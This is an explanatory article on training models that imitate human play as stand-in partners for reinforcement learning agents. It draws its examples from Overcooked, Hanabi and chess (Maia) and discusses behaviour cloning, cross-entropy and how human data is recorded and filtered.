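# Models that imitate people as stand-ins for them in reinforcement learning

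## Why agents practise with stand-ins for people

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error: it acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. A program that will work with people needs to practise with them, but it needs far more practice than people can supply. So researchers record some people doing the task, train a model to imitate them, and let the program practise with that model. Researchers call the model a human proxy, a human model or a virtual player. Here it is called an imitator, and the program that practises with it is called the partner agent. A good imitator makes mistakes where people do, because a partner agent that has practised only with flawless teammates may work poorly with real ones.

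### The basic ideas, in a corridor

Two people walking towards each other in a narrow corridor will pass if both step to their own right or both step to their own left. Otherwise they bump into each other. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) use a similar example in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* to show how a task can have two equally good solutions.

Suppose a robot joins the corridor. A clean pass earns 1 point and a bump earns 0, and people in this building step right 80% of the time. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so the people's policy is to step right with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2.

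*Self-play* trains the robot with copies of itself. The copies soon settle on one side and pass each other every time. But nothing in the training favours right over left, and a robot that settles on left will get past only 20 people in 100.

*Imitation learning* fits a policy to records of what people did. In its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, a model learns to predict the action the person took in each recorded situation. Here it yields an imitator that steps to the right 80% of the time. A robot controlled by that imitator will pass people successfully 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), as often as two people pass each other.

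The *best response* to a fixed policy is the policy that earns the most reward alongside it. The best response to the imitator is to always step right, which works 80% of the time, compared with 68% for a second copy of the imitator. This gap is the reason for training two models, since only the imitator has to be as erratic as people are.

### Overcooked and Hanabi

Much of the research uses two games, both fully cooperative: every player receives the same reward.

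*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified research version of Overcooked, a commercial video game about a busy kitchen. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. At each time step, each cook can move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact" with whatever is in front. The cooks put three onions in a pot, and the soup cooks for 20 steps. A cook then puts the soup in a dish and carries it to the serving counter, which earns the team 20 points.

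The floor plan makes this hard. In Cramped Room, the cooks keep getting in each other's way. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates them, with the ingredients on one side and the pots on the other, so neither can serve a soup alone. Coordination Ring poses the same problem as the corridor, because the cooks can both circle clockwise or both circle anticlockwise, but they collide if they go in opposite directions.

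Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, who can see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour, starting from the 1. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint uses one of eight shared tokens and points out every card of one colour, or of one number, in a teammate's hand. A discard restores a token. Playing a card that does not fit the stacks loses the team one of its three lives. Each card on a stack is worth a point, so the maximum is 25, but a team that loses its third life scores 0 (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, *The Hanabi Challenge*, 2019). Many papers still count the stacked cards when a team loses its third life, so two Hanabi averages are not always comparable.

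Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to spell out the colour and number of all 25 cards it wants to play. Players therefore also infer meaning from their partner's choice of hint. For example, if a partner points to a single card, that card is probably safe to play now.

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much a partner's choices convey beyond their literal content. For every card played, they computed the exact chance of failure given only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints, then compared the average with the actual failure rate. In 425 games from the website hanab.live, people failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal reading predicts. For simulated pairs of rule-based programs, the gap was −0.6 points. The site's community publishes a system of conventions,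 so casual players would probably show a smaller gap. An imitator still has to learn habits like these, which are not in the rulebook.

### Why people cannot sit in the training loop

Strouse and colleagues trained each of their Overcooked agents for a billion time steps. The people in their study played 300 steps a minute. At that pace, one person would have to play for more than six years without sleep to train one agent. Participants earned $10.74 on average for a session containing 20 one-minute games, so paying people for that much play would cost about $1.8 million. That covers only one agent, and the proposed training method needs 32 practice partners before the main agent starts training. On computers, a training run took three to eight days.

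Smaller projects also need more play than people have supplied. Carroll and colleagues trained one family of agents for between 5 and 11 million steps each, depending on the kitchen, but had only about 16 recorded human games per kitchen, or some 18,000 steps. For Hanabi, Bard and colleagues proposed 100 million turns as the *frugal* training budget and trained one kind of agent for 20 billion. A two-player game lasts about 65 turns, judging by the human games that Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues released with *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), so the frugal budget is about 1.5 million games. The full collection of human games from which that release was drawn, most of it kept private, holds 101,096 two-player games.

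Practising with people is slow as well as costly. A simulated turn of Hanabi takes around a tenth of a millisecond, so a learning algorithm that had to wait for a person to think would be idle nearly all the time. People also tire, and they change how they play as they get used to a partner. An imitator can play with a thousand candidate agents without changing, which is why Dizdarević and colleagues also use imitators as a standard test.

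Some companies train on live people. Cursor makes a code editor with a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how the company trains this model on whether users accept or reject its suggestions. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor gets feedback on Composer, its coding agent, within an hour of a suggested edit, and expects the wait to grow as agents take on longer jobs. This works because the interactions are happening anyway and users can easily ignore a bad suggestion, neither of which is true for a robot learning to share a corridor with people.

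### Why self-play works for opponents and fails for teammates

Self-play needs no people, and it has produced programs that beat the best humans at chess and Go. Why should the same method not produce good teammates?

Write $u(a, b)$ for the agent's expected reward when it follows policy $a$ and the other player follows policy $b$. Suppose self-play arrives at a pair $(a^*, b^*)$ in which neither side can do better by changing alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so $b^*$ is the reply that makes $u$ as small as possible. Whatever a human opponent does instead,

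$$u(a^*, b) \ge u(a^*, b^*).$$

In a cooperative game the teammate shares the reward, so $b^*$ makes $u$ as large as possible, and the inequality turns round:

$$u(a^*, b) \le u(a^*, b^*).$$

When a person plays differently from the players an agent practised with, the difference can only help the agent if the person is an opponent, but can only hurt them both if they are teammates. In a small example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent in a competitive game takes the branch where it expects 3 points and gets 7 because its opponent blunders. In the cooperative version, the agent heads for the branch worth 8, but its teammate makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst possible result.

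The guarantee has limits. In games with hidden information, such as poker, plain self-play can cycle, and reaching an equilibrium takes more careful algorithms, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) points out that, outside two-player games with a fixed total to divide, an agent can do badly against new players even when they are playing an equilibrium of their own. Self-play has nonetheless done well at six-player poker, which offers little scope for cooperation.

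Trouble with human teammates can come from human error, but it often arises when the person has done nothing wrong. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) describe a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and win a point if they choose the same one. Agents trained by self-play settle on an arbitrary lever and score a perfect 1.0 in training, but they match a stranger's choice only one time in ten. If one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1, two sensible strangers should both choose it because it stands out, but self-play would never choose it.

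Language is the extreme case, because an agent trained from scratch with copies of itself, and free to invent its own messages, would almost certainly not end up speaking English (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*). More computing power would not help, because English is no better for communicating with copies of itself than countless other codes.

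*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, through self-play without human data. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game, but in the full seven-player game, a single DORA among programs built on human data did no better than average. This is close to a controlled comparison, because the learning method was the same and the main change was that success in the seven-player game depended on fitting in with the other players.

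Tests with people support the same conclusion. Hu and colleagues found that people playing Hanabi averaged 9.15 points with a self-play agent and 15.75 with an agent whose training shuffled interchangeable labels, such as the card colours, to keep it from relying on arbitrary codes. These scores count the cards on the table even after a third mistake. Hu and colleagues call the results preliminary. The success of mixed teams of people and self-play agents at the video games Dota and Capture the Flag is an apparent counterexample, but Carroll and colleagues suspect that those teams did well because of the agents' individual skill.

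Self-play agents still do poorly with partners they did not train with. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one kitchen of Overcooked V2, a newer version of the game, they average 172 points with their training partner and 36 with a partner from a separate run of the same training. On another kitchen, the average falls from 145 to −81. The paper also shows that general-purpose coding agents, which write a policy as a program and revise it after trial games, score between 174 and 197 on the first kitchen with separately produced partners, without using recordings of human play. Models that imitate people are therefore one remedy among several, although the coding agents' partners were other programs, so the result does not show how well people would do with them.

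### The working cycle

Researchers who work with imitators record people, fit an imitator, check it against what people did, train a partner agent alongside it, test that agent with real people, and repeat. Kantack (2021) carried out most of these steps on a tiny scale in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*.

The recording consisted of 376 of Kantack's own decisions in Hanabi. The imitator scored each legal move on 12 factors, such as the chance of playing a useful card or losing a life, and Kantack adjusted the weights until its choices matched the recorded ones as often as possible. The best version matched 64.2% of them. This figure is probably too high, because the imitator was tested on the same decisions it was fitted to. Kantack then kept that version fixed as a teammate and searched for a second set of weights that raised the pair's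 joint score. In a contest at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, 21 people who had never met the agents played two games with each of seven entries. Kantack's agent won with an average score of 16.5. The test was small, at 42 games per agent, but the agent worked with strangers after learning from one person's habits.

Larger projects usually split the recordings and fit a separate imitator to each part. The partner agent practises with one imitator, and researchers test it with the other, the held-out imitator, so that it cannot look good merely by exploiting the quirks of its practice partner. Researchers still use the recordings that Carroll and colleagues made in 2019 for this. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) used 9 to 14 recorded games per kitchen to fit the practice imitator and 3 to 5 to fit the held-out one.

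The last step is to repeat the process, because the imitator becomes less reliable as the partner agent improves. The agent steers the game into situations that the recorded pairs never reached, so the imitator has no examples of what people do there. Carroll and colleagues, whose agents did better with people after practising with an imitator, propose as future work having people play with the current agent at intervals and retraining the imitator on those games as well.

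The cycle can produce rules as well as teammates. In the Democratic AI project, researchers optimised a rule for sharing out a group's money, using imitators as the group's members.

### Imitators and reward models

An imitator predicts what people do. It is easy to confuse with a reward model, which also learns from people and takes their place in training but predicts what they approve of.

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pieces of an agent's behaviour and say which they preferred. They trained a model to assign rewards that would explain those choices, then trained the agent to maximise the predicted reward. They used a model because some systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and asking people to score all of it directly would take far too much of their time. According to the survey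 *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), people may need to judge as little as 1% of the agent's actions when a reward model is used.

An imitator takes a situation and returns a probability for each action, so it can fill the place of another player, whereas a reward model scores a piece of behaviour and so replaces the task's own reward. In the corridor, two people bump into each other 32% of the time. A faithful imitator has to reproduce those bumps, but a reward model trained on the same people's opinions would presumably give each one a low score. An imitator trained to please people would therefore walk more smoothly than the people the robot will meet. The robot, if it were rewarded for resembling people, would keep bumping into them.

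Overcooked and Hanabi need no reward model because their rules define the score. Conversation has no such rules, so a project that trains a conversational assistant may need a reward model to judge the replies as well as an imitator to play the user.

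## Choosing the target: likeness to people, not score

An imitator has to copy people's mistakes as well as their good play, and it has to make those mistakes about as often as people do. If it errs too rarely or too often, the partner agent can learn the wrong plan.

### A plan that depends on the other player

Take the cooperative game from Carroll and colleagues, in which a risky plan pays 8 points, or 1 if the teammate makes a mistake, and suppose there is also a safe plan that pays 5 whatever the teammate does. If the person makes the mistake with probability $e$, the risky plan earns on average

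$$8(1-e) + 1\cdot e = 8 - 7e,$$

which beats 5 only when $e$ is below 3/7, or about 43%.

An agent that has practised only with a flawless partner has in effect learned that $e = 0$, so it always takes the risky plan and expects 8 points. If people err 30% of the time, the risky plan is still the right choice, although it averages 5.9 points. If they err 60% of the time, it averages 3.8, and the agent should have played safe. More practice with the same partner will not correct the agent's estimate of $e$, because that partner never errs.

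Training with a partner that errs more often than people do also makes the agent worse. If people err 30% of the time but the imitator errs 50% of the time, the risky plan averages only 4.5 points in training. The agent therefore learns to play safe, and with real people it scores 0.9 points a round less than it would with the risky plan.

An imitator that puts the error rate at 20% or 40% instead of 30% would do no harm here, because both figures are also below 3/7. But a real task contains many such choices, each with its own threshold, and nobody knows the thresholds in advance, so it makes sense to aim for the right probability everywhere.

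Carroll and colleagues describe a case of this kind in Overcooked. The person is near the dishes and a cooked soup, while the agent is beside a pot that needs another onion. Given the floor plan, it would be best for the person to turn round and get the onion while the agent delivers the soup, but the person will probably reach for a dish instead. An agent that expects perfect play also goes for a dish, and nobody gets the onion.

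### How training finds the right probability

Behaviour cloning usually works by minimising *cross-entropy*, the average of minus the log of the probability that the model gave to what the person actually did. Write $p(a)$ for the probability that people take action $a$ in some situation, and $q(a)$ for the imitator's probability. The cross-entropy splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)}_{\text{entropy of human behaviour}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

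The entropy measures how unpredictable people are. The KL divergence measures how far the imitator's probabilities are from theirs. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ and $p$ are the same. Training changes only $q$, so the entropy is fixed and minimising cross-entropy also minimises the KL divergence, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. The formula does not include the task's reward, and a person's mistake counts in the same way as any other action.

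The table below compares four possible imitators on the mistake that people make 30% of the time, assuming that people respond well the other 70%. Logarithms are natural. The last column gives the plan that an agent would learn from each imitator in the example above.

| Imitator's probability for the mistake | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Plan the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | infinite | risky |
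| 10% | 0.765 | 0.154 | risky |
| 30% | 0.611 | 0 | risky |
| 45% | 0.658 | 0.047 | safe |

The imitator that gives the mistake a probability of 30% gets the best score. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of predicted probabilities, makes the same point with the figures from the corridor example. When the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, only a prediction of 0.8 and 0.2 minimises the expected loss. The survey also notes that the loss becomes infinite if a single event occurs that the model gave no chance. A flawless player gives mistakes no chance, so by this measure it is a terrible model of a person. Carroll and colleagues found a similar but less extreme result when they used their agents to predict what people did in recorded games, with the imitators having a much lower cross-entropy than the self-play agents.

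Cross-entropy does not account for which errors matter for the task, so a better score does not guarantee a better partner agent unless the fit is exact. The last row of the table illustrates this. The imitator at 45% scores better than the one at 10%, but it is the only one of the four that leads the agent to the wrong plan.

Move-matching accuracy, the share of situations in which the model's most likely action is the one the person took, is an even coarser measure. All four imitators give the good response the higher probability, so all four match people 70% of the time. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that a right-or-wrong score depends only on which side of a threshold a probability falls. No model could score above 70% here, because people themselves are not consistent.

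In practice, a model never fits human play exactly. Nobody can count how often people make mistakes in a given chess position, because most positions in real games occur only once. After four moves by each player there are hundreds of billions of possibilities, according to Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess*. The model therefore has to generalise from similar positions, and it may blur together different ways of playing.

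Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, object to behaviour cloning for this reason. They propose swapping $p$ and $q$ in the KL divergence, which pushes a model that cannot fit everything towards a single way of acting. That is sensible for a robot that has to do the task itself, but it seems wrong for an imitator, because a model of the corridor that always stepped right would leave out the 20% of people who step left.

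### Maia and the weakened engines

In chess, researchers could test likeness to people separately from strength, because programs had long been far better than people and websites held records of a huge number of human games. Many players wanted weaker opponents to practise against, and the usual way to provide one was to limit how many moves ahead a strong chess program, or engine, could look. Researchers could test whether this limit made the engine play like a weaker person.

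McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested this on games from Lichess, a free chess website where the average player is rated about 1525. They drew 10,000 games at each of nine rating levels, from 1100 to 1900. They removed each player's first five moves, which people often know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds left. This gave them about 500,000 positions per level. They then counted how often each engine chose the move the person had played.

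Stockfish, the leading engine at the time, matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, depending on how far ahead it searched and whose moves it was predicting. Every version, even the one with the shortest lookahead, predicted strong players' moves better than weak players'. The strongest version available was also the best at predicting weak players' moves. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020) describes a weakened Stockfish as looking like "regular Stockfish chess with a lot of noise mixed in".

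The likely reason is that shortening an engine's lookahead causes different mistakes from the ones people make. An engine that searches three moves ahead covers those moves thoroughly but has little information about the fourth. A person may see a long plan and still overlook a threat on the very next move because another move was tempting.

Leela, an engine that learned by self-play, did a little better, matching up to 46% of moves. Researchers can weaken it by using a copy from earlier in its training, but those copies did not resemble players of any particular level either. One matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

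McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then took the kind of neural network that Leela uses and trained it to predict the move a person made. The result, Maia, was a set of nine models, one for each level. Each was trained on 12 million games, which would have been enough for Leela to go from random moves to superhuman play. The Maia models matched between 46% and 53% of human moves, and each did best on players at or near its own level. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, the Lichess announcement by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, gives typical figures of about 43% for Leela and 38% for Stockfish.

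A method that makes a chess engine stronger can also make it less like a human player. Engines normally search through possible continuations before choosing a move, and Leela gets much of its strength from this search. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small amount of search to Maia, the share of human moves it matched fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Maia could also predict mistakes. When people made terrible blunders, such as leaving a queen where the opponent could take it for nothing, Maia predicted the exact move about a quarter of the time. Maia Chess shows a position in which White can push a pawn to attack the enemy queen. The move is tempting but loses most of White's advantage. The models for levels 1100 to 1400 predicted it, and those for 1500 and above predicted the correct capture instead.

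Many of the mistakes weak players make follow a pattern, so a model can learn which ones to expect. It could not do so if weak players made the same good moves as strong players, with more random blunders in between. Because of the pattern, a partner agent can prepare for these mistakes by practising with a good imitator, but not by practising with a strong player that has random noise added.

Matching half the moves is better than it may sound, because the same person can choose differently on seeing a position twice. The ceiling is therefore below 100%, though nobody knows exactly where it is. Later models have come closer to it. On a shared test set, *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.1% for Maia-3, against 55.9% for Allie, 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia models.

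### Assuming that people choose well

A researcher with no recordings can still assume that people do whatever is best for the task. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, measured how well that assumption predicts what people do. They asked 190 people to play 30 short games each on an 8×8 grid, moving to a given goal without bumping into an AI-controlled player. They trained a behaviour-cloning model on most of the participants and tested it on about 17,000 decisions by 19 others.

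The assumption that people take the shortest path predicted 44.6% of those decisions, while the learned model predicted 79.0%. In a simpler single-player game on a smaller grid, the figures were 71.3% and 84.2%, so learning from people helped much less there.

The 55% of moves in which people differed from the model were not necessarily all mistakes, because a grid often has several equally short paths and a person may take a different one from the model. "Optimal" is a poor description of what people do, partly because they make mistakes and partly because more than one move can be optimal.

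Yu and colleagues then trained agents on each assumption. One agent learned by self-play, which in effect assumes that the person plays optimally, and another practised with the behaviour-cloning model. They tested both in simulation on 10,000 grids. With the behaviour-cloning model as teammate, the self-play agent scored 0.49 and the other agent 0.63. With a self-play teammate, the self-play agent scored 0.62 and the other agent 0.53. Each agent did better with the kind of partner it had trained for.

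The more informative test used 400 new participants, divided among five agents. The agent trained with the imitator did significantly better with these participants than the self-play agent. It did not do significantly better than agents trained with a varied group of simulated partners and no human data, so the experiment is stronger evidence against assuming perfect play than for copying people. The Democratic AI project also compared its imitators with simulated rational players, in an economic game.

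A compromise between perfect play and imitation is to assume that people usually choose well but sometimes make mistakes. The standard version, called *Boltzmann rationality*, makes the probability of a course of action proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{reward})$. A large $\beta$ gives nearly perfect play, and $\beta = 0$ gives random play.

The difficulty is that a single number, $\beta$, has to account for every mistake. In the example with the risky plan, the wrong response loses 7 points, and people make it 30% of the time if $\beta$ is about 0.12. The same $\beta$ implies that they would make a mistake that loses 1 point 47% of the time. Real people may instead often make the mistakes that lose many points and handle small matters well.

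A second problem is that Boltzmann rationality treats each of a person's mistakes as independent of the others (Laidlaw and Dragan 2022, *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*). If someone has walked to work by a roundabout route four days in a row, it still predicts the shortest route on the fifth. Laidlaw and Dragan found that in some environments Boltzmann rationality predicts people no better than a random baseline.

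Their remedy is to assume that each person follows a consistent and probably fairly good policy, and to identify that policy while watching the person act. In Overcooked, this predicted people about as well as behaviour cloning did, with far less human data. It relies on people being close to optimal most of the time and on the researcher knowing their goals. *More Than Irrational* (2025) instead models the cause of the errors, treating a strange choice as a reasonable one made by someone who has forgotten something. A model like that might predict mistakes in situations that no recording covers. Both methods are alternatives to copying, but they are still meant to predict what people will do.

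A capable general-purpose model is not necessarily a good stand-in for people. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that language models made consistent, rational decisions but did not decide the way people do.

### Do copied mistakes hold the imitator back?

One objection is that a model trained to copy people can never be better than they are. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this in *Transcendence*. Suppose a model learns perfectly from a group of players, each equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. Its probabilities are then the average of theirs. Its expected reward is also the average of theirs, so it cannot exceed the best player's. If half the players would earn 6 points and half would earn 4, the model would earn 5 on average.

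A model trained to imitate people can outperform them if it stops copying them exactly. *Temperature* is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest actions. At temperature 1, it chooses each action as often as its predictions say. At 0.5, a mistake with a predicted probability of 30% happens only about 16% of the time if there is one alternative, and near zero the model almost always takes its likeliest action. Zhang and colleagues trained a chess model on games by players rated at most 1000, and at a temperature near zero it played at around 1500. The players had made different mistakes, so the move the model considered likeliest tended to be a good one.

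The same thing happens to Maia, which plays the move it predicts is most likely. Anderson and colleagues compare the 1100 model to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes average out. *ChessArena* (2025) puts that model's rating on chess websites at about 1600.

Always taking the most likely action is an easy way to strengthen a chess program, but it makes an imitator a bad practice partner. In the example with the two plans, if people err 45% of the time, an imitator that does this never errs. The agent then learns the risky plan, which earns 4.85 points with real people, instead of the safe one, which would earn 5. An imitator should therefore choose at random according to its predicted probabilities, even though that lowers its score.

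But only the partner agent has to play well, and it can do better than the imitator it practised with, as it did in the corridor. Carroll and colleagues saw a similar gain with real people. In some kitchens, a person and an agent trained with an imitator scored significantly more than two people playing together, which copying alone would be unlikely to achieve.

People's mistakes still limit how much an agent and a human partner can score together. Carroll and colleagues trained one agent directly with the imitator they used for testing, so that it could adapt to its partner as fully as possible, and the pair still scored less than two self-play agents did together. Making the imitator more skilful would raise the score in training without making any real person play better.

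The objection is stronger when people can improve. In Cramped Room, self-play agents kept to one route to the serving counter, and some participants learned to stay out of the way. An imitator with fixed habits does not adapt like this, so an agent that practises with it cannot learn that a person would. Even if the imitator perfectly copies how people play now, the agent may underestimate how well they will play later.

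An imitator that plays badly is not necessarily like people, either. In three of the five kitchens, two copies of an imitator usually scored about as much as an average pair of people. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit they scored much less, which means that they were failing in ways that people do not. Carroll and colleagues suspect that their partner agent did less well with people in those two kitchens because it had learned to expect the imitator's mistakes rather than people's.

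## Recording human play and fitting the imitator

Carroll and colleagues' imitators failed in ways that people do not in two kitchens, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. These kitchens also had the fewest recorded games, 12 and 15, compared with 16 or 17 in each of the other three. This difference is probably too small to explain the failures, but all five imitators learned from very little play. What an imitator learns depends on choices researchers make before training, beginning with whose play to record.

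### Whom to record, and how much

Carroll and colleagues hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had them play in pairs for about 1,200 time steps per game. Behaviour cloning predicts one player at a time, so each game yields two records, one from each cook's position. The 18,000 recorded steps per kitchen therefore give 36,000 examples. These contain less information than 36,000 independent examples would, because a cook crossing the room makes much the same choice several steps in a row.

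Researchers get far more data when they can use games that people were playing anyway. The Hanabi collection of Dizdarević and colleagues has 46,525 three-player games in addition to its two-player ones. Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 on Lichess blitz chess games from January 2023 to July 2025, in which each player has only a few minutes. The extra data helps a great deal. Dizdarević and colleagues fitted one two-player Hanabi imitator to 1,000 games, which gave a cross-entropy of 0.87 on unseen games, and another to about 99,000, which gave 0.48.

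It also matters what the recorded people were responding to. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the Democratic AI project, studied a game in which a manager hands out money from a common pool to four players. Each player decides how much to pay back, and the repayments grow by 40%. Because the researchers could not know how the agent they planned to train as manager would behave, they recorded 537 games under many different managers. Some shared the money equally, some shared it in proportion to each player's last repayment, some mixed the two rules and some handed it out at random. The researchers later fitted new imitators to 990 games, including games that people had played under the trained manager.

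### What the filters remove

Carroll and colleagues dropped games that ended early and games with very low scores. The cut-off ranged from 150 points in Coordination Ring to 280 in Asymmetric Advantages, and they describe it as roughly what one person could earn alone. That doesn't explain the cut-off of 160 in Forced Coordination, where one person alone earns nothing. Such a filter is sensible for removing people who left the keyboard, but it may also remove pairs of beginners who keep blocking each other, and a partner agent will have to play with people like them.

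Filtering by score also changes the probabilities that the imitator learns. In the previous section's example of the risky and safe plans, suppose that people make the mistake in 50 of 100 games. If the cut-off removes 25 of those 50 games, 75 games remain, and 25 of them contain the mistake. The imitator learns an error rate of 33%, which is below the threshold of 43%, so the agent chooses the risky plan. With real people, that plan earns 4.5 points, while the safe plan would have earned 5.

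Selecting games by one of the model's inputs does not have this effect. Most Lichess players have middling ratings, so Monroe and colleagues sorted games into 22 rating bands and took at most ten per band from each batch of 20,000 games. Very strong and very weak players are therefore much more common in the training data than on the website. But the model receives the players' ratings, so it still learns what people at each rating do.

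Maia-3's training data also leave out every move after a player's clock first falls below 30 seconds, because hurried moves are erratic. The clock is not one of the model's inputs, so the model imitates unhurried play regardless of the time left. An agent that practised with it would be unprepared for a partner who is running out of time.

Koster and colleagues discarded the games in which a player dropped out, about 10% of the total. If people are more likely to quit when the game is going badly for them, the remaining players are more patient than people in general.

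The Hanabi recordings are selective mainly because they come from one website, where all the games follow the community's H-group conventions. Two-player teams average 23.1 points out of 25. The lowest two-player score is 1, so apparently no recorded pair lost its third life, which would have scored 0. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that the recordings still contain a variety of styles, because the conventions are a set of techniques that players combine differently according to their strength. But all these players belong to one well-drilled community. Someone who learned the game from the rulebook would not understand many of their hints, and the imitator has no examples of what that person would do next.

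### What the model takes as input

When recordings are scarce, it helps to simplify the input. Carroll and colleagues gave their reinforcement learning agents a complete map of the kitchen, but the imitators only 64 hand-picked numbers. Most give the positions of things relative to the cook: the other player, the serving counter, the nearest onion or dish, and the nearest pot at each stage of filling. The rest give the cook's position, the direction the cook is facing and whether an empty counter is alongside. The model can then use one example of a cook walking to the nearest half-full pot to learn something about the same behaviour elsewhere in the room.

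However, the imitator cannot respond to anything the researchers left out of its input. These 64 numbers describe only the present moment, so the imitator treats a partner who has given way three times exactly like one who never gives way.

Earlier positions can help a model predict human moves even in chess, where the best move depends almost entirely on the current position. When Monroe and colleagues added the seven previous positions to the input of a small version of Maia-3, the share of human moves it matched rose from 54.0% to 55.4%. Including 31 previous positions brought no further gain. The improvement was largest for weak players, and the researchers think the earlier moves help because they carry information about the player.

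In Hanabi, the imitator needs the history of the game, because what players know about their own cards comes from earlier turns. Dizdarević and colleagues used a recurrent network, which reads the game turn by turn and carries a summary forward. Its input includes only what the player being imitated could see at the time. If it included the player's own cards, the imitator would learn to act on knowledge that no real player has. They also shuffled the names of the five colours at random during training, with 120 possible orders, so that a game with a red hint also serves as an example for blue.

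Maia-3 also takes the ratings of both players. For a rating $k$, the input is a list of 128 numbers, $e_k$, which blends two lists learned in training:

$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000-k}{5000}.$$

The list $e_{\text{weak}}$ stands for a rating of 0 and $e_{\text{strong}}$ for a rating of 5000, far above any human's. For a player rated 1500, $\gamma$ is 0.7, so the blend is 70% weak and 30% strong. Every rating gets an input this way, even if few recorded players had that rating, and similar ratings get similar inputs. The predicted moves can still change unevenly as the rating rises, because the rest of the network can respond nonlinearly to the blend. Monroe and colleagues acknowledge that a single number could carry the same information, but they chose a list because researchers can later replace it with one fitted to a particular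 person.

### The loss for three recorded actions

Over $N$ recorded situations $s_i$ and the actions $a_i$ that people took in them, the cross-entropy is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln q(a_i \mid s_i).$$

Suppose the recording contains three actions by a cook. The cook steps left, to which the model had given a probability of 0.6, then picks up an onion (0.5), then walks into the other cook (0.1). The loss is

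$$L = \frac{0.51 + 0.69 + 2.30}{3} = 1.17.$$

A model that gave all six possible actions the same probability would have a loss of 1.79, so this one has learned something. But about two-thirds of its loss comes from the collision. Suppose an adjustment to the network doubles the probability of the collision to 0.2 but lowers the probabilities of the two sensible actions to 0.55 and 0.45. The loss still falls, to 1.00. Training repeats such adjustments many times over all the recordings.

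Some papers report $e^L$, called the *perplexity*. Here it is 3.2, so the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely actions.

The method needs a list of possible actions, but a repayment can be any amount. Koster and colleagues therefore divided the range from nothing to everything the player had received into ten bins, and trained the network to predict which bin the repayment would fall in. During play, the imitator chooses the most likely bin and picks a random amount within it.

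The loss doesn't include the score, but researchers often use the score to decide which version of the network to keep. Dizdarević and colleagues kept the version that scored highest over 5,000 games with a copy of itself. Koster and colleagues kept four versions that earned a lot under the hand-designed managers and little under the random one. Choosing by score can exclude imitators that predict single actions well but play badly over a whole game. It can also favour an imitator that plays better than the people it copies, so it deserves the same suspicion as filtering the recordings by score.

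### Holding games back for a second imitator

Carroll and colleagues randomly divided the games into two groups, one for the practice imitator and one for the held-out test imitator, before splitting each game into its two players' records. This order kept the two records of a game from going to different imitators. They used 15% of each imitator's six to nine games to check the fit. They trained five versions of each imitator and picked a pair by hand so that the test imitator scored slightly higher, reasoning that real people would probably outscore a copy of them.

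*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* uses 70% of its human data to fit the practice imitator and 30% to fit the test imitator. In the Forced Coordination layout, the test imitator is fitted to only three games, so it represents at most six people.

When the data is divided by game, the same person can appear in both the training and test sets. Dizdarević and colleagues set aside 858 two-player games for the final test, but regulars on the website probably appear in both sets, so the test measures how well the imitator predicts familiar players in new games. Yu and colleagues tested their grid-game model on new people, which is a harder task.

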